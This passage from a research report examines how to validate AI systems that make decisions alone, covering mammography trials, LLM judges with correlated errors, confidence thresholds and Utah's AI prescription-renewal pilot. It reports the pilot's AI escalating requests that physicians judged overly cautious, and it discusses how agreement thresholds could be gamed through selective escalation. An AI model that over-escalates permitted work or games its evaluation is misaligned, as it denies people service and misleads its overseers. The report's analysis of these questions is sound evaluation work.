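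The system's maker, IDx, funded the trial, but an outside contractor locked the software and kept the company from seeing the results until the end. The FDA authorised the system partly on this evidence, making it the first autonomous diagnostic AI authorised by the agency in any field of medicine. Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues also used a reading centre to test a later system on more than 1,200 patients (*Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*, 2026).

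Agreement with ordinary eye specialists would have been a poor test of the system. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists examining patients' eyes detected 33%, 34% and 73% of the disease found by the same grading method. Those studies involved other patients, so they don't show that the system outperformed specialists by that much. But if a specialist had found a third of the 198 cases, a perfect system judged against that specialist would have appeared to raise about 130 false alarms.

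An almost identical system had a sensitivity of 97% in a laboratory study, where experts set the standard by looking at the same images as the system. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the fall to 87% in their trial partly to its richer reference images, which could reveal disease that the system's photographs didn't show. They also mention that the trial's photographers were less experienced and its patients less selectively chosen.

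The insurer's panel has the same limitation as the laboratory experts if it reads only the file the system read. For a random sample of claims, the insurer could send a loss adjuster, who inspects damage in person, to look at the fence and talk to the neighbours. That would cost much more than six minutes of a handler's time, but it could uncover mistakes that nobody could find from the file.

### Waiting for the outcome

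A reading centre still relies on people's judgement. The Swedish MASAI trial of breast screening instead measured what happened to patients. Its main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers not detected at screening but diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. An interval cancer counts against a screening method even if every reader agreed that the mammogram was clear.

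*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for 105,915 women randomly assigned to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, an AI system sent low-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

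| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Interval cancers per 1,000 women** | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| **Share of cancers found at screening** | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| **Specificity** | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial was a non-inferiority test that allowed the AI group up to 20% more interval cancers. Its rate was 12% lower, with a 95% range from 35% lower to 18% higher, so it passed narrowly. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) presents the 12% as a reduction caused by AI, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

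The raw counts also show why the trial needed to follow the women after screening instead of only counting detections. AI-supported screening found 338 cancers, 76 more than the 262 found by ordinary screening, but the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screening round, and some might never have caused harm.

*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that MASAI reduced radiologists' reading work by 44.2%. At least one radiologist still read every mammogram, so the trial supports reducing radiologists' review, but not delegating the task. In another trial, summarised by cancer.fr (2026), no radiologist read the low-risk mammograms. Reading work fell by 63.6% and screening found 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 6.3, but 14.8% more women were recalled for further tests, so the recall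 rate failed the trial's non-inferiority test. Detection and recall rates can't show how many cancers were in the mammograms that nobody read.

The choice of standard can greatly change a system's score. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran Google's system on old mammograms from 115,973 British women and counted cancers diagnosed over the following 39 months. The system had flagged 54.1% of them, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader. Counting only the cancers found at the original screening raised the system's score to 91.3%. Human readers had found those cancers, so that score is close to a measure of agreement with them. It excludes the 1,125 cancers diagnosed later, about a quarter of which the system had flagged.

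### When can outcomes replace agreement?

A bad outcome doesn't always mean the decision was wrong. Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, had radiologists look again at the mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. On 82 of them, the radiologists could find no sign of cancer even in hindsight. Some of the 45.9% of cancers that Google's system failed to flag may therefore have shown no visible sign either. Similarly, a customer who claims again six months after the insurer makes a payment may just have been unlucky twice.

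Outcomes are most useful when they arrive soon, exist for every case and have a clear meaning. The hospital-stay predictions at Great Ormond Street could be checked against outcomes of this kind, since every stay had a definite length. Breast screening meets fewer of these conditions. MASAI enrolled its last women in December 2022 and published its final results in January 2026, by which time most organisations would have replaced their AI system. It also had to enrol more than 100,000 women to observe 175 interval cancers. Running a new system on old cases with known outcomes, as Kelly and colleagues did, avoids the wait but still requires many cases.

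The insurer's main difficulty is that it rarely finds out whether a rejected claim was valid. In the earlier example, the screening system rejected 70 claims, 30 of them wrongly. If one in ten of those 30 customers appeals successfully, the insurer sees three reversals and might conclude that 4% of the rejections were wrong, instead of 43%. If customers who write poor English appeal less often, the insurer will also miss more of the system's mistakes about them. Medical researchers call the general problem verification bias. *The American Society for Microbiology collaboration with the CDC* describes how it arises when the truth is known only for a small and possibly unrepresentative group of patients.

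A lender could partly solve this problem by approving a few rejected applicants at random and seeing who repays. An insurer can't do the same, because paying a claim doesn't reveal whether it was valid. It has to investigate a random sample of rejections, whether or not the customer complains, and a smaller share of approvals. Appeals and fraud findings can still reveal particular mistakes, but they can't supply an error rate on their own.

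### Can a second AI model check the first?

Panels are expensive and outcomes are slow, so the insurer may want to have a second AI model check the first one's decisions. Suppose each model is wrong on 5% of claims. If their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong on only 2 or 3 claims in 1,000. But if their mistakes had a correlation of 0.39, the share on which both were wrong would be:

$$0.05^2 + 0.39 \times 0.05 \times 0.95 \approx 0.021$$

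The second model would then miss 21 of the first model's 50 mistakes.

The figure of 0.39 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), which tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. An answer counted as correct if it matched the majority answer of 100 people. By a common statistical formula, the nine models provided as much information as about 2.2 independent votes (9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39)). When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent votes would have been right 99.99% of the time. The models' majority vote was 72.0% accurate, compared with 71.8% for the best single model, and it did worse than the best model on two other datasets.

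Some of those sentences were ambiguous, so a few of the shared "mistakes" may be reasonable readings. Differences in difficulty, however, explained little of the shortfall. Results are similar on questions with definite answers. On legal questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

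Better models may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models and found that the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend.

Using a model as the reference standard also recreates the problem of the imperfect handler. Kim and colleagues found that an AI judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted mistakes that it shared, and underrated more accurate models. In an example from Goel and colleagues, a Qwen judge marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, even though the Llama model did better on multiple-choice versions of the questions, with 51% right against 41%.

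Choosing a model from a different family probably helps. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used AI judges to check product data, found an average error correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families. Its 21 judges were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, but unlike Kohli's panel, together they clearly outperformed every individual judge.

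More recent models may also differ more than these results suggest. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) compared three leading models that checked whether AI agents' work met written criteria. Their errors overlapped by an average of only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the errors were independent. If two models made errors independently, each on 10% of cases, both would be wrong on only about 5% of the cases that either got wrong.

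In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 samples of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, all written by one model. Two reviews by that model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a different model together found 56.7%. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the benefit may have come from that model's ability rather than from mixing models. Even the mixed pair missed more than 40% of the errors.

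A second model can still help the insurer choose which claims people should read, because when two models disagree about whether to approve a claim, one of them must be wrong. The insurer learns much less when they agree. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that checks for contradictions fail when models consistently make the same mistake. The insurer should therefore include claims on which both models agree in the random sample it sends to the panel.

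## Can only part of a task be delegated?

In selective delegation, an organisation delegates the cases that the AI system handles reliably and keeps expert review for the rest. In the simplest version, the system gives each answer a numerical confidence score and acts alone when the score is above a threshold.

Suppose the insurer's system and its handlers decide 1,000 claims independently and agree on 920. An agreement rate of 92% is too low to delegate the whole queue. But when the insurer sorts the claims by the system's confidence, most of the 80 disagreements turn out to be near the bottom:

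| Claims delegated, most confident first | Coverage | Disagreements among them | Disagreement rate | Upper bound on the rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 30% | 0 | 0% | 1.0% |
| 600 | 60% | 6 | 1% | 2.0% |
| 800 | 80% | 24 | 3% | 4.2% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 80 | 8% | 9.6% |

Coverage is the share of all cases that the system decides alone. The error rate is the share of those delegated cases that it gets wrong, and here any disagreement with the handlers counts as an error. The last column gives the one-sided 95% bound used earlier for whole queues. If the insurer delegates the 600 claims on which the system is most confident, the system agrees with handlers on 99% of them. The handlers decide the other 400, which include 74 of the 80 disagreements.

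On those 400 claims, the system and the handlers disagree 18.5% of the time. A manager who sees the correction rate rise from 8% to 18.5% might conclude that the system has worsened, when only the mix of claims under review has changed. Since nearly one draft in five would be wrong, the insurer should also consider hiding these drafts until handlers have made their own decisions.

### Setting the threshold

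An insurer that wants a disagreement rate of at most 1% might set the threshold at 600 claims, where the observed rate is exactly 1%. But the true rate is about as likely to be above 1% as below it. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) measured how often this approach fails. They had AI models predict which of two summaries or chatbot answers people would prefer, set a threshold on 500 cases with known human answers, and tested it on other cases. They repeated this for 1,000 random splits. When they chose the loosest threshold at which GPT-4 met the agreement target on the 500 cases, it met a 90% target on new summaries in only 47.5% of runs, and an 85% target on new chatbot answers in 54.4%.

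Their own method uses the upper bound instead of the observed rate. It tests the strictest threshold first, loosens it step by step in an order fixed beforehand, and stops at the first failure. With a 2% limit, the insurer would pass the test at 300 claims, narrowly pass at 600 and fail at 800, so it would delegate 600. With a 1% limit, it would delegate only 300. Testing several thresholds usually requires stronger evidence for each one. This procedure doesn't, because the insurer can go wrong only by passing the first threshold that is truly too loose, and the chance of that is at most 5%.

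The method guarantees the following, except for a small probability $\delta$ that the held-out cases were misleading:

$$P(\text{system agrees with experts} \mid \text{confidence} \ge \lambda) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

$\lambda$ is the chosen threshold and $\alpha$ is the highest acceptable disagreement rate. The insurer's $\delta$ is 5%. Jung and colleagues set $\delta$ to 10%, and their method met its targets in about 91% of runs, as intended. It decided 55.7% of the summaries and 63.2% of the chatbot answers, using stronger models only when the cheaper ones' confidence was too low. The cases it left undecided were also harder for people, with the majority view getting 81.5% of votes on average, compared with 90.2% on the cases the models decided.

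### Conformal risk control

*Conformal Risk Control* (2022) offers a different guarantee, which can cover many kinds of harm. The insurer gives each claim a loss between 0 and 1, for example 1 if the system decides the claim alone and disagrees with the handler, and 0 otherwise. It then chooses the loosest threshold $\lambda$ that satisfies:

$$\frac{n\hat{R}(\lambda) + 1}{n + 1} \le \alpha$$

Here $n$ is the number of held-out claims, and $\hat{R}(\lambda)$ is their average loss at that threshold. Adding 1 to the total loss treats the next claim as if it were certain to go wrong. This guarantees that the expected loss on the next claim is at most $\alpha$. With 1,000 held-out claims and a limit of 1%, the delegated claims can include up to nine disagreements, since (9 + 1)/1,001 is just under 1%.

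So a 1% limit lets the insurer delegate more than 600 claims by this method but only 300 by the previous one, mainly because this loss counts the system's mistakes as a share of all claims, including those that handlers decide. If the nine disagreements are among 650 delegated claims, the rate on the delegated claims is 1.4%. The standard method can't limit that rate directly. It requires a loss that never increases as the threshold becomes stricter, and the rate can increase if a stricter threshold removes claims the system got right.

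The guarantee is also weaker because it holds only on average over the held-out samples the insurer might have drawn, so the threshold set from any one sample may be too loose. Even when the average loss is low, rare mistakes can be very expensive. *Conformal Risk Training* (2025) extends the method to limit the average loss in the worst cases, which would suit an insurer more worried about one £150,000 mistake than many small ones.

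Both approaches assume that future cases resemble past ones. Jung and colleagues assume that the held-out and new cases are drawn independently from the same source. Conformal methods need only exchangeability, which *NL2RCtrl* (2026) defines as the probabilities staying the same when the cases are reordered. If someone shuffled next week's claims into last month's, nobody should be able to tell which were new. A big storm would break this assumption by changing the kinds of claims that come in.

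Jung and colleagues tested a mild violation of the assumption by setting thresholds on answers from some chatbots and applying them to answers from others. The method still met its targets in more than 90% of runs. A storm is probably a bigger change than a new chatbot. Retraining the system also requires a new threshold. Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee applies to delegated claims on average, not to each kind of customer separately.

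### How reliable are confidence scores?

The guarantees hold even when confidence scores are poor, but the system may then be able to decide only a few cases alone. A well-calibrated model is right on 90% of the cases where it reports 90% confidence. When Jung and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo to state its confidence, it matched people's preferences on 72% of chatbot answers. Its stated confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 21.5 percentage points, mostly because it was overconfident.

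A threshold set on held-out cases can correct for overconfidence if right answers still tend to score higher than wrong ones. If a system gives 99% confidence to its right answers and 96% to its wrong ones, a threshold of 98% separates them. But GPT-4 Turbo's stated confidence was also poor at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, with an AUC of 0.55, where 0.5 is chance. The probability that the model assigned to its answer did somewhat better, at 0.64. Newer models may be better calibrated than these 2024 ones, so the insurer should measure its own system.

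One reason for poor calibration is that the model generates its stated confidence as text, and ordinary training doesn't force that figure to match how often the model is right. Preference training can also make the underlying probabilities too extreme. In the earlier example, two out of three handlers favoured approval, but the trained model gave it a probability of 99.8%.

Jung and colleagues got better scores by prompting the model separately with a few past judgements from each of five people and averaging its answers. The AUC rose to 0.72 and the average calibration gap fell to 9.5 points. The results were almost as good when the judgements in the examples were randomly assigned (0.71 and 11.3 points), so most of the benefit seems to come from asking several times with different prompts. The insurer could try this with past decisions from five handlers.

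### Learning when to defer

A confidence threshold doesn't account for whether the handler would do any better. If the system gets 80% of a certain kind of storm claim right and handlers get 70% right, passing those claims to handlers would increase mistakes. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train a system to pass a case to the expert when the expert is more likely to be right.

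Their method adds a third answer, "pass to the handler", to "approve" and "reject". The model divides its probability among the three, and the loss for one claim is:

$$L = -\log p_{\text{correct}} - h \log p_{\text{pass}}$$

Here $p_{\text{correct}}$ is the probability the model gives to the correct decision, $p_{\text{pass}}$ is the probability it gives to passing, and $h$ is 1 if the handler decided the claim correctly and 0 otherwise. Giving more probability to the correct decision always reduces the loss, but passing reduces it only when the handler was right. The model therefore has to learn the correct decision only for claims the handler got wrong, and can concentrate on those kinds of claims.

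Mozannar and Sontag tried this on small photographs, using real people's labels to simulate an expert who was right 95.2% of the time. With their method, the model and expert together were right on 96.3% of the photographs. A simpler method, which trained the model separately and then compared its confidence with the expert's, reached 95.1%, no better than the expert alone. But it let the model decide 79% of the photographs, compared with 52% under Mozannar and Sontag's method, so it saved more of the expert's time.

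The method needs correct answers from a source other than the handlers, such as panel verdicts or outcomes. If the insurer treats its handlers' decisions as correct, $h$ is always 1 and the best strategy is to pass every claim to a handler.

Dividing the work can also make decisions less fair. In another experiment, a model and a simulated expert checked tweets for hate speech and offensive language. The model's false-alarm rate was 23 percentage points higher for tweets in African-American English than for others, and the expert's was 3 points higher. When the researchers combined the two by comparing their confidence, the gap grew to 45 points. The researchers' own method of combining them was not significantly fairer. The insurer should therefore check the combined decisions for customers who write poor English, even if it has already checked the system and the handlers separately.

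Later research allows for several experts, so a system could choose between a storm specialist and a fraud specialist. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) notes that, in theory, training with the 2020 method or its extensions may fail to find a perfect division of work even when the model is capable of one.

### Criteria other than confidence

In *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare*, Jia, Evans and colleagues (2025) propose sending each case to the AI system alone, to a clinician alone, or to a clinician who sees the AI system's answer. They argue that the system's confidence alone shouldn't decide which cases a person sees. A team of clinicians and developers would write the criteria in advance, considering the type of task, the patient's history and other results, how critical the decision is, the system's confidence, and the known weaknesses of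 the system and of people.

One proposal divides the reading of bowel biopsies, 30–40% of which are normal, between software and pathologists. If the patient has a history of transplants, the biopsy goes straight to a pathologist, because the software hasn't learned to recognise a rare complication. If the software is confident that a biopsy is normal and the doctor who took it also saw nothing wrong, the software could issue the report alone. If the doctor saw something abnormal, a pathologist reads the biopsy however confident the software is. If the software is confident that a biopsy is abnormal, it goes to a pathologist along with the software's answer. When the software isn't confident, the pathologist can ask for its answer but doesn't see it automatically.

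The most useful idea here for the insurer is to require evidence that doesn't come from the model. For example, the system might pay a fence claim without human review only if its confidence is high and the nearest weather station recorded a storm. Jia and colleagues, some of whom have ties to the company behind the software, haven't tested how well their criteria work.

The York criteria keep some decisions with people because of what is at stake. Suppose the insurer's system is wrong on 1% of fence claims, worth £600 each, and on 0.2% of house fire claims, worth £150,000 each. Its mistakes cost an average of £6 per fence claim and £300 per fire claim, even though its error rate on fires is one-fifth as high. Ruling out an error rate above 0.2% would take about 1,500 fire claims without a mistake, or nearly three years at ten a week. Mistakes on fire claims are also harder to reverse, because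 paying a month late can't undo a month in which a family had nowhere to live, while a fence can be paid for late.

The insurer could therefore exclude house fires from delegation whatever the agreement rate, as Utah's scheme excludes certain drugs. Software should apply the exclusion before checking the confidence score, and base it on simple facts such as the type of claim and the amount. Otherwise, a system that gives wrong answers about fires with high confidence scores would decide those claims alone. Handlers could still use the system on these claims. For the most critical decisions, Jia and colleagues would ideally combine the clinician and the system, with the clinician seeing the system's answer.

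### Chest X-rays with nothing wrong

Large studies have examined selective delegation using AI systems that identify normal chest X-rays and leave the rest to radiologists. Vasilev's *Autonomous artificial intelligence for sorting results of preventive radiological examinations* describes a 2025 Moscow study of 575,549 screening examinations. AI systems classified 54.8% as normal, and 0.05% of all examinations had a clinically significant discrepancy. *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs* (Storey, Chung and colleagues, 2026) reports a silent trial at five NHS hospital sites, where the system classified 12,422 of 63,083 X-rays (20%) as normal. Experts found 31 clinically significant misses, also 0.05% of all X-rays.

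Although the percentages match, the error rates differ greatly on the cases that the systems would have decided alone. The 31 British misses were among 12,422 X-rays, a rate of 0.25%, or 1 in 400. The Moscow rate was about 0.09%, or 1 in 1,100. The delegated cases are the right denominator for comparing systems for selective delegation, because a system that refers nearly every case to a human will always have few mistakes as a share of the total.

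A review of 11 studies by Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026), *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, found coverage ranging from 15.0% to 99.8%. Much of the variation in accuracy came from whether the patients were in hospital or part of the general population. The review concludes that the technology is ready for clinical use, but rates the certainty of the evidence as low and five of the studies as having a high risk of bias. An insurer whose mix of claims differs from another company's can't assume that it will achieve the same coverage. Oxipit, a Lithuanian company that sells an autonomous chest X-ray system, begins by running it on a hospital's own past X-rays to estimate how many the system can report alone.

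Most of these results show what the systems would have done, because radiologists still read the X-rays. Autonomous reporting is illegal in the UK because a person must sign off every report, according to *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026). According to Oxipit's own case study, its system could report 15–20% of X-rays as normal at Leiden University Medical Centre in the Netherlands, but the law still requires a physician to validate each result.

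Breast screening in Germany gives some idea of how much a second look at "normal" cases helps. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, an AI system tagged 154,891 mammograms as normal in the group where radiologists used it, and radiologists still found 20 cancers among them. The system also warned radiologists about suspicious mammograms they might have overlooked, and those warnings led to 204 cancer diagnoses. The insurer could likewise have its system warn handlers when it confidently disagrees with their decision on one of their 400 claims.

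### What happens to experts who see only hard cases?

Selective delegation may save less time than its coverage suggests. Suppose the 600 easy claims take handlers four minutes each and the 400 hard ones take nine. Delegating the easy claims cuts the week's work from 100 hours to 60, so 60% coverage saves only 40% of the time. Jia and colleagues warn that it is misleading to report a fall in cases as an equal fall in workload. The insurer can avoid this mistake by timing both kinds of claims before it decides how many handlers it needs.

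Handlers might also lose their sense of what an ordinary claim looks like. If they used to reject 50 claims in 1,000, and 45 of those are among the 400 they still see, the share they reject rises from 5% to 11%, which may make them more suspicious of every customer. Nash and colleagues raise the same concern about radiologists, who need to see normal X-rays regularly to stay confident about calling one normal, and about trainees, who learn from a broad mix of cases. Nash and colleagues also expect that seeing mostly difficult cases would cause more fatigue and mistakes.

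These risks are plausible, but neither paper measures them, and removing routine cases could also improve human review in some ways. Vasilev and colleagues argue that radiologists who read mostly normal images may be more likely to miss an abnormality. A handler with fewer routine claims may likewise pay more attention to each one.

Nash and colleagues suggest more frequent breaks, mixed lists and a random allocation of normal cases. The insurer could return 50 of the 600 delegated claims to handlers each week without marking them. Reviewing these would take a little over three hours and would also provide a blind audit of the system. It would do little to restore the old mix, since handlers would still reject about 10% of the claims they saw. New handlers would need a separate training queue of ordinary past claims. The 50 claims are more useful for testing handlers' judgement. If handlers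 start to reject more of them, and a panel finds that the claims were valid, the handlers have become too suspicious.

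## What happened when Utah tied AI prescribing to agreement with physicians?

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can sign agreements that temporarily waive state rules for companies that want to test an AI product, in exchange for data. In October 2025, it signed one with Doctronic to let the company's AI system, which answers health questions, renew prescriptions.

Renewal looks like a good task to delegate, because a physician has already chosen the drug and dose. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, which the parties signed despite its title, requires patients to prove their identity and photograph the pill bottle or its label. The system checks the prescription against Surescripts, a database of prescription records, and asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines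 and new illnesses. It then recommends a renewal of 30, 60 or 90 days or escalates the request to a physician. It can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

### Two agreements, one pass mark

Utah later made a second agreement, this one with Legion Health, which renews psychiatric prescriptions. Both pilots move from prior review to retrospective review and then to sampled audits.

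| | Doctronic | Legion Health |
|---|---|---|
| **Drugs** | 191 common drugs, from asthma inhalers to antidepressants | Maintenance psychiatric drugs, such as antidepressants |
| **Prior review** | First 250 patients | First 250 requests |
| **Retrospective review of every case** | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests |
| **Sampled audits** | 5–10% of renewals each month | A random sample each month |
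| **Agreement required** | Measured, but no pass mark | More than 98%, then more than 99% |

Doctronic's agreement with Utah lists the system's rate of agreement with physicians as a benchmark in all three phases but sets no minimum. The state can end the agreement at any time and for any reason, but without a threshold set in advance, it could treat an agreement rate of 91% as either a success or a failure. Doctronic must report separate agreement rates for the renewals its system accepts and those it denies, which a single overall threshold would not distinguish.

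Legion's system also has fixed limits. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, the system can't renew antipsychotics or benzodiazepines, and it must pass a patient to a clinician at once if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania or pregnancy.

Press reports describe a stricter rule for Doctronic than the signed agreement does. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026), citing Politico, reported that physicians would review the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class, and Medical Economics (2026) reported much the same. The signed agreement, which is the better authority because it binds the company, counts 250 patients across all drugs. Its drug list has at least nine classes, so the press version would require at least 2,250 reviews in total. Under the signed version, the 250 patients might include only a handful who take blood thinners.

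The sources also disagree about the second phase. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check 10% of cases, but the signed text requires physicians to review every decision for 1,000 patients. The Office's director can amend the plan in writing, so the rule may have changed. If it has, the phase is much weaker, because if there were 10 serious mistakes, a random 10% sample would miss all of them about 35% of the time.

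The two agreements also count renewals differently. A patient who renews three drugs counts once towards Doctronic's 250 but three times towards Legion's. Matt Pavelle, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that many patients come back almost immediately for a second or third prescription. Those requests share a medical history, so one error in how the system interprets it may affect all three.

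### The 99.2% figure in the application

Doctronic supported its application with a study of 500 urgent-care video visits, in which its system's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time. Both of the company's founders co-authored the study. Deseret News (2026) mentioned the comparison when the state announced the pilot in January 2026.

The same study found that the system's top diagnosis matched the clinician's in only 81% of visits. The diagnoses differed in about 95 visits and the treatment plans in only 4, so in at least 91 visits the plans matched although the diagnoses didn't. This can be reasonable, since two viral infections may both call for rest and fluids, but it suggests that matching a treatment plan was a fairly easy test. Experts also reviewed the visits with different diagnoses and judged the system's performance better in 36.1% of them. As in the discrepant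 analysis described earlier, a review limited to disagreements can't find mistakes that the system and the clinician shared.

Even a perfect score on these visits would reveal little about renewals. Urgent care mostly deals with a new problem, while a renewal depends on whether anything has changed since a physician chose the drug. Evidence of a change may be in a blood test that the patient doesn't mention. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) also describes chronic disease care as the setting where a patient's long-term records are most informative, and warns against treating it as interchangeable with urgent or emergency care.

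### The first five months

The state published its first results on actual renewals in May 2026. Doctronic's system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician to review those recommendations agreed with 91% of them. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as laboratory results. The system escalated the remaining 28%. Physicians agreed with 69% of the escalations and judged the other 31% overly cautious.

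The actual sample was small, but for every 1,000 requests these percentages come to:

| | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| **System recommended renewal** | 655 | 65 (wanted more information) |
| **System escalated** | 193 | 87 (thought it overly cautious) |

The overall agreement rate is therefore about 85%, and kappa is about 0.61. Recommending renewal every time would have matched the physicians on about 74% of requests. These calculations assume the 69% and 31% apply to all escalations, but Fierce Healthcare's wording suggests they may cover only those made for clinical reasons.

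None of these figures would meet Legion's first threshold, which allows at most 4 disagreements in 250 requests. At 91% agreement, 250 recommendations would produce about 22 disagreements. Fierce Healthcare gives no sample size, but chance could plausibly explain the gap only if the sample were very small. Even with only 45 recommended renewals, where 4 disagreements would mean 91% agreement, a system with a true agreement rate of 98% would do that badly only about 1% of the time.

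The comparison is still somewhat unfair to Doctronic. Its system handles a much wider range of drugs than Legion's, and a physician who asks for a blood test hasn't decided that the renewal is wrong. Most of these disagreements seem to come from missing information, which calls for a more complete file.

#### How 91% became 97%

The state also reported that at least one physician considered the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases, after a second physician reviewed those where the first wanted more information. This higher figure is still below Legion's 98%, and it comes from another discrepant analysis, because no second physician checked the renewals that the first had approved.

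Suppose the system recommends 200 renewals. The first physician approves 182, and a second approves 12 of the other 18, for a total of 194. The system scores 97% if approval by one physician is enough. Now suppose a second physician also reads the 182 and questions 9% of them, the same share as the first physician did. Both physicians have then approved about 166 renewals, so the system scores 83% if approval requires both.

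The Office's explanation is that physicians also disagree with each other. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the system as often as they agreed with each other. If that is right, it is a strong point in Doctronic's favour. It also makes Legion's threshold look odd, because physicians who agree with each other on only about 91% of renewals would almost certainly fail a 98% test. But the second reviews in the published results can't establish how often physicians agree, because they covered only cases that one physician had already questioned. To measure that rate, the state would need two physicians to independently review a random sample of requests.

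#### Who did the reviewing

The reviewing physicians worked for Doctronic, which benefits if the system passes. They also judged each renewal on the information the system had gathered. If the system failed to ask about a new symptom, a physician reading the file might have no reason to suspect a problem and so would agree with a mistaken renewal.

The state has started an independent evaluation to validate the data Doctronic reported, and the state's slides also list an inquiry about the personnel involved. The evaluators could correct for biased reviewers, but they would have to question some patients again or look at their full medical records to find out what the system failed to ask.

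#### Should the system escalate less?

The state accepts the 31% of escalations that physicians considered unnecessary. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* quotes the state's data sheet: "For a new system like this, overcaution is appropriate and welcome." An unnecessary escalation only takes some of the patient's time, since Doctronic offers a free video visit to patients whose requests its system doesn't clear, while a renewal that should have been stopped could injure someone.

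Doctronic has a financial reason to see it differently. It charges $4 per renewal and normally $39 for a video visit, so each free visit uses a physician's time without bringing in the usual fee. Its other co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. If the system had approved every request that physicians thought it had escalated unnecessarily, it would have recommended renewal in about 81% of cases instead of 72%. The extra approvals would come from cases that the earlier version had escalated, so the 91% figure wouldn't apply to them. The company would need to test the new version from the start.

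If the state counts only recommended renewals toward a threshold like Legion's, a company can raise its agreement rate by escalating all but the easiest requests. That could be a sensible form of selective delegation, but the public can't tell it is happening unless the state publishes the escalation rate with the agreement rate.

### The medical board's call for suspension

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) urged the Office to suspend the pilot immediately, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. They complained that the board had learned of the agreement only after the system was live, and they disagreed that renewals are routine. In their view, every renewal requires a fresh judgement about the dose, side effects, interactions with other drugs and whether the medicine still works. Without that judgement, patients may stay on outdated treatment for months or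 years.

The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the directors of the Office and the licensing division replied that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a physician was still approving every renewal. They therefore considered the pilot "already operating safely at the standard of care". They also objected that the board had written its letter outside a public meeting. They said the second phase would begin only after Doctronic demonstrated "consistent safety", but didn't define that with a number. They invited the board to examine the agreement and escalation rates as data came in.

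Physicians' approval is a good reason not to stop the first phase, but the board was mainly worried about what would follow. The more the state relies on physicians to make the first phase safe, the less a good safety record in that phase shows about the system alone. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported that the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents from the company or the public. Doctronic had rated its disagreements with physicians as "minor-to-moderate" risk at most. An outside team that tried to break the system had found vulnerabilities, though the Office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The Office didn't yet have robust evidence that the pilot helped patients.

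The board and the state also compare the system with different standards. The board describes how physicians ought to renew prescriptions, while the Office's memorandum describes common practice, in which a covering clinician works through a queue of requests with little individual review. A system could match that practice and still fall well short of the board's standard. Measuring agreement with physicians can't show which standard Utah should apply, and if the physicians review requests as quickly as the memorandum suggests, even 99% agreement wouldn't answer the board's objection.

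### Missing records and riskier drugs

The Office wrote its memorandum in May to decide whether Doctronic should have to see a patient's full medical record before renewing a drug. Surescripts can show that a patient collected a medicine, but it doesn't reliably show a recent blood test, a hospital stay or a new diagnosis of kidney disease.

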